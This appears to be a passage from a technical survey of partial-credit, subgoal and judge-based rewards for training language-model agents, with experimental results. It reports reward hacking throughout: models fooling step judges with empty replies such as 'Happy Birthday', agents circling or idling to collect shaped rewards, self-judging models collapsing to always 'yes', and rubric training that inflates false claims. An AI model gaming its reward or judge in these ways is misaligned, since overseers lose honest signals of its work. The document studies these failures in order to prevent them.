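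The implementation may not always follow this rule. The prompt for the language model that draws the graph includes an instruction not to let a final answer replace specific derivations, so some correct answers reached by an unexpected route may have earned less than full credit.

The mathematical case for the method concerns the signal-to-noise ratio of the training update, which compares the average update with its random variation. Fu and colleagues consider a task with n points. They assume that the agent reaches a point with probability p once it has reached all the points that point depends on. The last column below shows how the ratio changes when p is 1/2 and n grows from six to twelve. The formulas describe long tasks, so these figures are only a rough guide.

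| What earns credit | Ratio is proportional to | From 6 points to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | p^(n/2) | Falls to an eighth |
| Share of points, credited to the whole rollout | 1/√n | Falls by about 30% |
| New points, credited to the turn that reached them, in a chain | A constant | Stays the same |
| The same, with independent points | √n | Rises by about 40% |

Crediting the whole rollout is noisier because bad turns share the credit for good ones, and these errors cancel out only over many rollouts. Crediting each turn with its own points avoids these errors but ignores what the turn makes possible later. A turn that gains one point but blocks the next would still be credited for the point it gained. The mathematical model excludes this case because, in the model, the chance of reaching a point doesn't depend on how the agent reached the earlier ones.

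Fu and colleagues tested the method on increasingly long tasks by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on machine-generated word problems with 8, 16 or 24 operations. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after the same amount of training.

| Reward | 8 operations | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Final answer only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Judge's view of whether each chunk is correct | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
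| Points, credited to the whole rollout | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Points, credited to each chunk | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

Rewarding only the final answer was enough on the short problems, but crediting points to each chunk roughly doubled the solve rate on the longest ones. Rewarding chunks for being logically correct did no better than rewarding the final answer alone, perhaps because a step can be correct without bringing the answer any closer.

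The points helped only when the model also earned a reward for a correct answer. Without that reward, the solve rate on the longest problems was 6.3%, lower than when the model was rewarded only for the final answer. Fu and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers helps the model learn to format its answers and finish within its token budget.

They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 382 mathematics problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts. Rollouts could run to about 4,000 tokens in training and about 16,000 in the test. Training on the final answer alone left the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts at 2.3%. Training with hints from the start of a solution, the method of Qu and colleagues, raised it to 6.3%, and training with point matching raised it to 14.8%. Point matching without the rule that a correct answer earns every point reached 9.3%.

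That rule mattered much less when training rollouts could be twice as long. The model solved 12.5% of the problems with the rule and 11.7% without it. When the training problems were easier and the final answer already gave a usable signal, the method no longer had a clear advantage over ordinary group-relative training. It scored 2.5 points lower on one set of 2025 competition problems and 2.5 points higher on another. The evidence therefore supports partial credit mainly for tasks that the model almost never finishes.

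### When a certain failure earns more than a likely success

Fu and colleagues prove that point matching and the terminal reward have the same optimal policies, provided that some policy reaches the goal *almost surely* (with probability 1). This is because a rollout can earn at most n points, and it earns all n only if it reaches the goal. If one policy always does so, any policy that sometimes fails earns fewer points on average.

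Hard tasks often have no such policy. Suppose an agent can repair a program in two ways. The cautious way always reaches four of the six subgoals but never finishes the repair. The other way, rewriting the faulty module, succeeds half the time and otherwise earns no credit.

| Approach | Terminal reward | Share of subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious repair, never finished | 0 | 0.67 |
| Rewrite, works half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |

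If these are the agent's only options, partial credit makes training favor the approach that never works. Every successful rollout still scores higher than every failed one, but that approach has the higher average score over many rollouts.

With this method, unlike with a potential that ends at zero, a failed rollout keeps the credit for its progress. This lets the agent learn from groups of failed rollouts, and it also makes the example possible.

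The assumption fails in some of the paper's experiments. Fu and colleagues note that the best behaviour in training is to collect as many points as possible when the token budget is too short to finish a problem. They place their competition mathematics experiments either in this range or in one where the budget is merely tight. In the tight range, the model learned to guess an answer early and stop. The proof therefore doesn't cover the result on the 382 hard problems, although the model solved more of them once it had a longer budget.

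Some designers cap partial credit, so that a failed rollout can earn at most c, a number below 1. A success earns 1. This doesn't remove the problem, since the cautious repair would still win with any credit above 0.5, but a low cap limits the damage. Let p* be the highest solve rate that any policy can reach on a task. The policy that reaches it earns at least p* on average, while a policy with solve rate p earns at most p + (1 − p)c. The second can be optimal under the capped reward only if

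p + (1 − p)c ≥ p*,

which means that it gives up at most

p* − p ≤ c(1 − p*)/(1 − c).

If some policy always succeeds, p* is 1 and the success rate doesn't fall, as in the proof by Fu and colleagues. If the best policy succeeds half the time, a cap of 0.1 can lower the success rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while a cap of 0.5 can lower it by all 50, to zero.

In coding, a developer can reward a patch only when it passes every test, or reward it in proportion to the number of tests it passes. Researchers compared these two rewards in November 2026. A proportional reward should leave out tests that passed before the patch, because otherwise an agent could earn most of the reward by changing nothing.

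A low cap on partial credit doesn't have to weaken the signal from failed rollouts. Standard group-relative training divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if every rollout fails, credits of 0, 0.05 and 0.1 produce the same advantages as credits of 0, 0.5 and 1. This also removes some of the cap's protection, because a group of failures pushes the model towards partial credit equally hard at either scale. Fu and colleagues leave out the division. When they restored it, the solve rate on their longest word problems fell from 19.1% to 7.1%, though they didn't test whether this effect was the reason.

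### Subgoals from the proposer's own attempt

Subgoals can come from a reference solution. In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu and colleagues get them from the proposer, which carries out each task before setting it. Whenever the proposer completes a meaningful part of the task, it can declare a subgoal, and the system records what has changed since the start. The system records the final state in the same way.

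The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the task description. Its reward is 1 if its final state matches the recorded one. Otherwise, its reward is the share of subgoals whose recorded states it matched at any point. For example, if the subgoals of an expense claim are saving the receipts, entering the amounts and attaching the files, a solver that completes only two gets 2/3. A program makes all these comparisons, so no judge is needed.

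The table gives success rates in two simulated text worlds and in AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps. The AppWorld results are for a 30-billion-parameter model, and the others are for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Version | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer writes tasks without acting | 59.3% | 4.8% | 29.5% |
| Proposer acts first, solver earns only the final reward | 65.7% | 24.7% | 45.8% |
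| Proposer also declares subgoals, solver earns partial credit | 84.3% | 42.9% | 59.7% |

Training on AppWorld's human-written tasks gave 62.7%, so self-play with subgoals came within 3 points without using any of those tasks. Each benchmark scored the models by its own criteria for a finished task, so the gains aren't just extra partial credit. On AppWorld, the gains were concentrated on tasks that need many operations, where the terminal reward should be least informative. By the end of training, 22% of the solver's rollouts received no reward, versus 39% without subgoals.

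However, the last two rows differ in more than the solver's reward. In the full version, the proposer also earns a bonus for each subgoal it declares, unless the subgoal repeats another. The proposer went from declaring about 0.8 subgoals per task to 2.3, and a larger share of its actions contributed to the final task. The solver therefore practised on different and probably better tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment measures both changes together. Separating them would require training two solvers on the same tasks, one with partial credit and one without.

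The reward rule also gives a rollout that meets every declared subgoal but fails the task a full 1, the same as a success. If all eight agents in a group save the receipts, enter the amounts and attach the files, but only four submit the claim, all eight earn 1. Their equal rewards provide no training signal about submitting the claim, the step that separates success from failure. When a task has only one subgoal, reaching it is enough to earn 1. Capping the reward for failed rollouts at any value below 1 would fix this, because every success would then earn more than every failure.

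### A learned measure of progress

In many environments, a program can't compare states so easily. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) trained a web agent with MiRA, a method in which a network learns to estimate progress. They tested it on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on sites for shopping, maps, discussion and software development.

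Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the subgoals for each task and judges which ones an attempt has completed. The method then turns the completed subgoals of successful attempts into a smooth measure of progress. If an agent completes the first of three subgoals at step 2 and the second at step 4, its progress is 1/3 at step 2, 1/2 at step 3 and 2/3 at step 4. The network P learns to predict these numbers from the actions so far and the current page. During reinforcement learning, each step earns an extra

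α[P(s′) − P(s)],

where α sets the size of the added reward.

Completing subgoals predicted success, but far from perfectly. About 21% of attempts that completed every subgoal still failed the task, and about 40% of successful attempts skipped at least one. A reward that required every subgoal would have penalised many good solutions. The share of subgoals completed was more useful, since attempts that completed more were more likely to succeed.

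The success rate of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model rose from 6.4% to 43.0%, but much of this gain came before any reward for subgoals. Imitating demonstrations raised it to about 31%, and reinforcement learning without the progress network reached about 35%. The subgoals therefore account for about 8 of the nearly 37 points, which is still a useful gain of about 13 tasks out of 165.

Wang and colleagues correctly say that practical methods like theirs relax the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Their claim elsewhere in the paper that their subgoal rewards improve training "without biasing the agent against the primary, ground-truth objective" is therefore too strong. The added reward resembles a change in potential, but the potential keeps changing as the network trains, and the formula leaves out the discount factor used in the rest of training. The formula also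 deducts nothing at the end, so a failed attempt can keep credit for its progress.

Their argument for the stronger claim is that a separate network predicts final success and never learns from subgoals. This doesn't prevent bias, because the agent itself learns from the sum of the two rewards. A small α limits this bias, much as a low cap does.

After training, the agent got stuck midway in about 21% of attempts, down from about 33% after imitation alone. But it stopped at the wrong place or with the wrong answer more often, in about 31% of attempts. Wang and colleagues saw this rise in all their trained agents and attribute part of it to the judge that scored final success in training. The judge often accepted an attempt for reaching the right page, without checking the answer. A weak final check does more damage as agents make better progress, because more attempts reach it.

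### How many subgoals to reward

Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *StructRL*, tested whether using more than a few subgoals helps further, with simulated kitchen robots on 16 tasks, such as packing a lunch. A language model divides each task into subgoals, and a program checks each one in the simulator, for instance by testing whether the chicken is in the bowl.

A subgoal earns credit only once, and only after the agent has completed the subgoals it depends on, so closing an empty lunchbox earns nothing. Faster work earns more. The reward for a subgoal is

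0.6 / (1 + T/T_d),

where T is the time the robot took and T_d is the average time in the demonstrations. A robot that matches the demonstrations earns 0.3 per subgoal, and finishing the task earns 2.

In a test that added the parts of the reward one by one, the terminal reward alone gave a success rate of 41.3%. Adding a fixed reward for each checked subgoal raised this to 47.4%, adjusting that reward for speed raised it to 47.9%, and requiring the right order raised it to 49.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the fixed subgoal reward.

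Yin and colleagues then divided the tasks into smaller and smaller subgoals. The finest divisions rewarded small movements, such as bringing the gripper slightly closer to an object. The bottom row shows the number of subgoals multiplied by 0.3, which is roughly their total reward, compared with 2 for finishing the task.

| Subgoals per task, on average | 0 | 1 | 2.4 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 29 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
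| Success rate (%) | 40.2 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 50.4 | 46.6 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 37.6 |
| Approximate reward for all subgoals | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 8.7 | 15.6 |

The success rate peaked at five subgoals, and with 52 it was lower than with none. The decline began at about the point where the total reward for subgoals exceeded the reward for finishing the task. To test whether this caused the decline, Yin and colleagues kept 14 subgoals but capped their total reward, which raised the success rate from 44.1% to 47.7%.

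The cap recovered only part of the loss, so fine subgoals had another problem. A movement that usually comes before a result is a weaker sign of progress than the result itself. In another test, the robot kept the five subgoals per task but earned the reward slightly earlier in each movement, for example before it had fully grasped a straw, and success fell from 50.4% to 47.4%.

Some robots collected the subgoal rewards and then stood idle until time ran out. Rewarding speed more heavily discourages delay on the way to the next subgoal, but it has no effect on a robot that has already collected its rewards. The order of the subgoals and the check on each one were sound, so this failure came from the rewards themselves.

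Success also depended on the source of the subgoal signal and how training assigned credit. On a separate set of ten tabletop tasks, rewards from checked subgoals produced a 96.6% success rate, compared with 94.2% for rewards from a model trained to estimate progress from video. A second robot model showed a similar gap. On the kitchen tasks, success fell from 49.1% to 44.9% when Yin and colleagues replaced PPO with group-relative training on each rollout's total reward. PPO can credit a reward to the movement that earned it, so the drop is consistent with Fu and colleagues' finding that it helps to credit each part of a rollout separately.

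### Rewards written by a language model

Many of these methods rely on a language model to choose subgoals. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) went further and had a model write the whole added reward as a Python function. They used PPO to train small networks as agents in grid worlds. The table gives average success over ten runs on five of the tasks.

| Task | No added reward | Written once | Revised after trial runs |
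|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, small room | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% |
| Key and door, larger room | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| Key and corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| Gap in a wall of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

A reward function written in a single attempt helped on two of these tasks, where the agent rarely succeeded without help, and hurt performance on the other three. Results also varied widely between runs. In the larger room, one function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect these rewards, like the bicycle that circled its starting point, and solved the task only about 5% of the time. Other functions contained mistakes about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions.

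To catch such mistakes, Wang and colleagues ran a short trial with each function. If the agent's average reward was above 0.5 but it solved fewer than 20% of its tasks, the system warned the language model that the agent might be collecting reward without finishing the tasks. The model could then revise the function up to three times. This test requires a separate measure of success because, judged by the added reward alone, an agent walking in circles would look like one that was learning well.

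The large gains in the last column don't come from this diagnosis alone. When the model saw only the trial's success rate and average reward, the revised functions reached 68.6% in the larger room and 11.5% in the corridor. With a fixed list of common mistakes but no diagnosis of the trial, they reached 87.6% and 70.7%. When Wang and colleagues gave the models the list and full documentation before the first attempt, revision brought no statistically clear improvement in any of six comparisons, which covered three language models on two tasks.

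The warnings could also be wrong. In a smaller test with three runs per condition, removing the check for high reward with low success raised the corridor result from 71% to 100%, apparently because the check had prompted changes to functions that were already working. A low success rate early in training can mean either that the reward is faulty or that the agent needs more time, and a short trial isn't always enough to determine which.

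### Fading the bonus to zero

A developer can also make partial credit temporary by *fading* it, which means multiplying the credit for failed rollouts by a weight w that falls from 1 to 0 during training. In the earlier example, the cautious repair earns 2w/3 and the rewrite earns 0.5, so the rewrite becomes the better approach once w drops below 3/4. When w reaches 0, the objective is the fixed terminal reward again, and the earlier bonus no longer affects which policy is best.

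The timing matters because the agent can learn from the terminal reward alone only if it sometimes succeeds. If w reaches 0 while the agent still finishes the six-subgoal task one time in 64, 88% of groups of eight again give no signal. If the partial credit has first raised its success rate to 80% at each subgoal, it finishes the task about 26% of the time, and only 9% of groups give no signal. The developer can therefore use the solve rate to decide when to reduce the bonus.

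Waiting too long to remove the bonus carries a different risk, because after thousands of steps of partial credit the agent may try only the cautious repair. All its rollouts then fail and, without the bonus, earn 0, so the terminal reward has no successful rewrite to reinforce. Before removing the bonus, a developer should check that the agent still tries other approaches.

Fading also works badly with the usual form of group-relative training. When every rollout in a group fails, dividing by the standard deviation cancels w, except for the effect of a tiny constant that many implementations add to the divisor. The incentive to earn partial credit is then almost as strong at a weight of 0.01 as at 1, and it stops abruptly when w reaches 0. To make the change gradual, the developer can leave out the division or apply the weight after it.

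Wang and colleagues, who developed MiRA, suggest fading their subgoal rewards as future work. The closest experiment here is by Liu and colleagues in *Explorer-Zero*. After 200 steps of self-play with partial credit, they trained the same models for 150 steps on human-written tasks. The 30-billion-parameter model reached 69.2% on AppWorld, compared with 62.7% for a model trained only on the human-written tasks. On ScienceWorld, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 63.3%, compared with 49.6%. The self-play stage also gave these models more training and a different set of tasks, so the comparison shows that early partial credit can be part of a successful training method, but not how much the switch away from it contributed.

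## Scoring steps with a judge when the outcome cannot be checked

A developer who rewards subgoals can notice a bad reward as long as a program still checks the finished task. There is no such check for advice on whether to enter a market, so even the final reward is a judge's opinion. Keeping the scoring rule fixed then preserves the judge's errors, and the developer has no trusted result against which to test the subgoal rewards.

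Suppose an agent researches whether a bicycle maker should start selling in Poland and writes a report with a recommendation. A developer could reward the steps along the way like this:

1. A language model divides the work into a plan, a set of sources, an argument and a conclusion.
2. A judge gives each part a *step score* from 0 to 1. Papers often call this a process reward.
3. The training system combines the four scores into a reward.
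4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The first stage can produce subgoals that don't lead to the goal. For example, collecting twenty sources may have little to do with whether the advice is good. In the MiRA experiments, some attempts completed every subgoal and still failed the task. Nobody can count how often this happens with market reports, because nobody knows which reports succeeded.

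The judge can also be fooled, perhaps by a confident tone or a source that only sounds relevant. Adding up the scores can reward a report simply for having more steps. A model that writes the subgoals, does the work and scores it can raise its reward by setting easier subgoals or scoring more generously.

### Ten chances to fool the judge

Suppose the developer splits the report into ten judgements, and each has a 5% chance of being exploitable, meaning that some trick earns the credit without the work. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one is exploitable is

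1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The ten judgements are probably not independent, because one judge usually makes them all. If confident wording wrongly raises its score in one judgement, it probably does in others. In the extreme case where the judgements share every weakness, the chance stays at 5%, but a single trick is then enough to earn all the credit.

The calculation also leaves out how much a trick adds to the score and whether the agent finds it. If a score is the average of ten equally weighted judgements, exploiting one adds at most 0.1. But the agent may find tricks over thousands of training rollouts, especially when the same criterion recurs on many tasks. The 5% probably also varies between questions, because it is easier to judge whether a report gives each competitor's prices than whether the report is good.

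Splitting a judgement can also reduce random error. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) prove in *Soft-SVeRL* that the average of K independent yes-or-no judgements has a variance of at most 1/(4K). The standard deviation is at most 0.16 for ten judgements, compared with up to 0.5 for one. Averaging partly cancels random errors, but it doesn't cancel exploitable ones, because training moves the agent towards the answers that the judge overrates.

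### Adding the scores or taking the worst

The table shows three possible reports. The second has a good plan and good sources but a poor conclusion. The third adds three planning steps to the second.

| Report | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound throughout | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| Poor conclusion | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.68 | 0.2 |
| Poor conclusion, padded | The same, plus 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.77 | 0.2 |

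Padding doubles the sum of the step scores and raises their average above that of the sound report, but it does not change the minimum. However, an agent that writes only a plan and stops gets a minimum of 0.9, so scoring by the minimum gives agents a new incentive to leave out the hard parts.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the two rules on mathematics problems, using a method called PURE. They first trained a judge on a large set of solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. They then used its step scores to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. To approximate the minimum, PURE multiplies each score rᵢ by a weight

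exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T), with T = 0.1,

and then adds up the results. For the unpadded report with the poor conclusion, the conclusion would get 99% of the weight.

One wrong solution in the paper shows why summing fails. It had three steps of general thinking about the problem, then six steps of working. When each step's credit was the sum of its own score and all later scores, the thinking steps got 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six working steps got negative credit. Training on this attempt would make the model more likely to write general thinking and less likely to work through the problem. With PURE's weights, all nine steps got negative credit, and the first wrong step got the most negative credit.

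| Reward | Average over five sets of mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% |
| Step scores, summed | About 30% after 80 steps |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3% |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3% |
| Minimum, plus known answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The runs that summed the step scores collapsed at training step 25, even when the model also earned reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems. When the minimum step score replaced the sum, training on step scores worked as well as training on checked answers, and it took about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests. This success for a learned judge was measured independently, since every test problem had a known answer.

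Most of the lead in the last row comes from one set of 40 problems, on which the model scored 82.5% with the two rewards combined and 60% with either reward alone. On the other four sets, all three methods average between 45% and 46%. With two other starting models, though, the combination led by 2 to 4 points.

Taking the minimum only delayed reward hacking. Around step 270, the step scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The judge scores each step without access to later steps, so it gave these harmless openings high scores even though no solution followed. Reward hacking occurred in every run that relied on step scores alone. Cheng and colleagues prevented it by using known answers for a tenth of the problems.

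Another version also had trouble with the number of steps. Its baseline penalised attempts with more steps, so the model learned to put everything into one step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps separately.

The researchers could see all these failures because they recorded whether the answers were correct, even in runs that didn't use correctness for training. If the task had been writing market reports, they would have seen only the rising step scores.

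### Tying step scores to the chance of success

The scores in PURE measure whether each step looks right by itself. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, instead trained a judge to estimate h_t, the probability that an attempt goes irreversibly wrong at step t, given that it was sound until then. The step score is

r_t = log(1 − h_t).

The scores for a whole attempt then add up to the logarithm of the judge's estimate that the answer is right:

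Σ r_t = log[(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T)].

If the chances of going wrong at three steps are 10%, 20% and 50%, the estimated chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%. Step scores are never above zero, so extra steps can't raise the total. Summing scores is therefore harmful only when an agent can gain reward by adding unnecessary steps.

Zhang and colleagues derive this reward from Ng and colleagues' theorem on potential functions, using the logarithm of the estimated chance of success as the potential. The theorem guarantees that adding a reward of this kind preserves the best policy for the original reward, but that doesn't help here because the main experiments had no other reward. The potential also isn't set to zero at the end. Training therefore maximises the judge's own estimate of success, including its errors.

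The method still did well. The table shows average results on six sets of mathematics problems for models that started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training reward | Step scores alone | With checked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step scores | 36.9% | – |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| Scores tied to success | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Checked answers only | – | 43.7% |

With ordinary step scores, reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the model's answers became long and repetitive. Training on the scores tied to success avoided this and even beat training on checked answers. Part of that lead comes from the 2024 AIME, where the model reached 43.3% using only the scores tied to success and 30% using only checked answers, a difference of just four problems.

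Although the tests were independent of the judge, the judge had been trained on solutions labelled with whether the final answer was right and where the first mistake occurred. The method therefore still depends on checked answers, but the checking happens earlier. To do the same for market reports, a developer would need a large collection of them with known outcomes. Zhang and colleagues also tried the judge on biology, business, health, history and physics, where it usually chose better answers than the alternatives did. But this judge had also been trained on labelled steps, and the test involved choosing among finished answers, without reinforcement learning.

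In another experiment, which tested the effect of poorer labels, the judge picked the best of several solutions to each mathematics problem. Without labels for the first mistake, its picks were right 47.0% of the time when it chose among 8 solutions and only 38.2% when it chose among 128. With all the labels, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6% with the same change. A larger set contains more good solutions, but also more bad ones that the judge overrates. Reinforcement learning searches in a similar way, with far more attempts.

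### Replacing steps with a checklist

Dash and colleagues have a language model turn each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A judge answers each question about the response, and the reward is the share of items that pass. A checklist fixes the number of judgements before the agent begins, so extra planning steps add no items. An empty report should fail nearly all of them.

Dash and colleagues give the example of a request for two mystery books in a numbered list, with an author and a reason for each, ending with "Happy reading!" The request has five requirements, and the score is the fraction that a response meets. A response that omits the books' authors scores 0.8, and one that ignores the request scores 0. By the same rule, a market report with a sound plan, sources and argument but the wrong recommendation would score 0.75 on a checklist that weighted those four items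 equally.

To distinguish real improvement from success at fooling the judge, the researchers trained on instructions that a program can check, such as requirements on length, format and keywords. They withheld the program during training and tested the model with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts that a program scores. A 7-billion-parameter Cohere model scored 73.9% before training, 84.2% after training with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, and 85.0% with GPT-OSS-120B. When the program supplied the reward instead, the model reached 88.9%.

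The gain depended on both the checklist and the judge, as scores from an earlier point in training show.

| Checklist written by | Judge | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | The untrained model | 73.8% |
| The untrained model | GPT-OSS-20B | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-20B | 82.4% |
| Nobody (the true constraints) | GPT-OSS-20B | 85.9% |

On the untrained model's responses, GPT-OSS-20B wrongly passed about 28% of the failed checklist items. It recognised 87% of the satisfied items, but only 48% of the fully correct responses when it judged each response as a whole. Training on its whole-response judgements reached 80.8%, 3.4 points below training on checklists. With the stronger judge, training on whole-response judgements did slightly better than training on checklists, reaching 85.6%.

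This is the clearest success for judged subgoals, because a program not used in training confirmed it. It is weaker evidence about market reports, because their quality is much harder to break into yes-or-no items than a request for a numbered list.

### What the rubric leaves out

For open-ended work, developers commonly use a *rubric*, a checklist with a weight for each criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with around 26 criteria per question. They used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in separate runs.

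Each judge was compared with a panel of three stronger models from different companies. The comparison, made at regular intervals, covered the criteria for which the trained model had just begun to earn credit and measured the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

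With the weak judge, most of the new credit late in training was for criteria the model hadn't met. The 5% in the ten-judgement example is optimistic by comparison, although it was the share of judgements with a weakness, while these figures are the share of new credit that is wrong.

The most common error was to pass a criterion with two requirements when the response met only one. For the market report, a judge might give credit for "names the main competitors and compares their prices" when the report only names them. The judges also credited claims that a response only implied, and accepted related ideas in place of the required one. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, with nearly the same proportion of each type.

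The second problem in the study persists even with a better judge. The panel of three models compared the original model with the one trained on medical questions using the strong judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its responses became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and under 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues think this imbalance explains the decline, though they didn't test it by training with different weights.

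*RubricArmor* (2026) describes a generated rubric that checks only whether an answer names the right capital, so an answer that adds a false statement still gets full marks. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) offers a way to look for omissions like this before training. An attacker writes a dishonest answer to a question that the evidence can't settle, and a judge applies the generated rubric to this answer and an honest one. A market rubric that requires a firm recommendation could fail this test whenever the honest answer is that the data are inconclusive.

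Developers can also make a rubric harder to exploit during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly leaves out 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. It scores all the rollouts in a group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. On science questions, this raised the score that a stronger judge gave an 8-billion-parameter model by up to 7 points late in training, from 50.4% to 57.4%. On medical questions, the gain was 2 points.

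Leaving out criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without the method and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. The method is weaker when rubrics contain repeated criteria. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has an even chance of being left out, all three are left out together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried leaving out similar criteria as a block, which worked better.

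Another option is to revise the rubric as the agent changes during training. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains agents to write research reports, does this and argues that fixed rubrics written by the same model only slow reward hacking.

### A model that judges its own work

Dash and colleagues also tested using one network to both write and judge responses. Training can then increase the reward either by improving the responses or by making the network more likely to answer "yes" as the judge. In the simplest version, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The researchers call this *always-yes collapse*.

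They countered it by also training the network as a judge, using examples with known labels and some of its own recent responses. They had it judge each item several times and penalised "yes" answers on responses that had failed overall. The best combination reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a small gain of about 3 points. Every stabilised run used labelled examples, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can remain an accurate judge of itself without outside labels.

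*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model that writes its own criteria could also raise its reward by producing a few trivial ones that are easy to meet. For the market report, it might require only that the report have an introduction and mention Poland. Even a substantive criterion stops giving a training signal once every attempt satisfies it, as *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) points out. That paper's remedy is to reward the model for criteria that distinguish between attempts and correlate with a reference signal, but unverifiable domains lack a trustworthy reference.

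### Self-play with a judge that keeps learning

When outcomes cannot be checked, self-play needs a judge to score the solver's work and a way to keep that judge useful as the solver improves. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains the proposer, solver and judge in turn. The proposer writes requests, such as one for a marketing plan for a new coffee shop, and gets a higher reward when the judge gives the solver's responses low scores. The solver's reward is the judge's score. Training uses the requests on which the solver's scores vary most.

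The judge then learns from pairs of responses in which one response is assumed to be better. In half the pairs, the solver's response counts as better than the proposer's attempt at the same request, because only the solver has been trained to answer requests. The other half use subgoals. The proposer divides a request into three to five parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the answers. The combined response counts as better than the solver's single attempt at the whole request.

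These labels don't come from the judge's own scores, so they can't directly reinforce its existing errors, but they can still be wrong. When Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the responses, the solver beat the proposer in 87.9% of pairs in the first round and about 66% later. The combined response's win rate was 21.1% in the first round and stayed below half through the third, before rising to 70–80%. So in those early rounds, the judge was learning to prefer the combined response even though dividing the work into subgoals usually made the result worse.

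The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. *R-Zero*, which uses majority votes as its answers, is included for comparison.

| Training | Tests with checkable answers | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| *R-Zero* | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| Three models, judge frozen | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Three models, judge also learns | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The model improved for all ten rounds, whereas *R-Zero* peaked after two. With a frozen judge, the model still made most of this improvement, keeping pace for about three rounds and then levelling off. On a separate benchmark, the judge's accuracy at choosing a plainly written good response over a more elaborate bad one rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, so it should be less likely to reward polish over quality.

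The results on mathematics, reasoning and instruction following are stronger evidence than the open-ended scores, because they don't depend on taste. Two language models that played no part in training assigned the open-ended scores, but one of them is from the same Qwen family as the solver. The gains were much smaller for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, at 1.9 points on the checkable tests and 0.4 on the open-ended ones.

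*J-Zero* shows that a learned judge can support self-play for longer than one might expect from the ten-judgement calculation, but not that the market advice would be right. A judge can learn to give higher scores to complete, well-organised plans for a coffee shop without any data on whether the shop made money.

### When the second judge shares the first one's taste

Several of these studies measure quality with a second, stronger judge. Yang and colleagues explain why this can reveal reward hacking even though no judge is perfect. In their medical run, the training judge's score climbed to 72% while the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% and then fell. A constant bias in either judge would shift all of that judge's scores equally, so it couldn't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rose, although a bias that grows as the responses change could.

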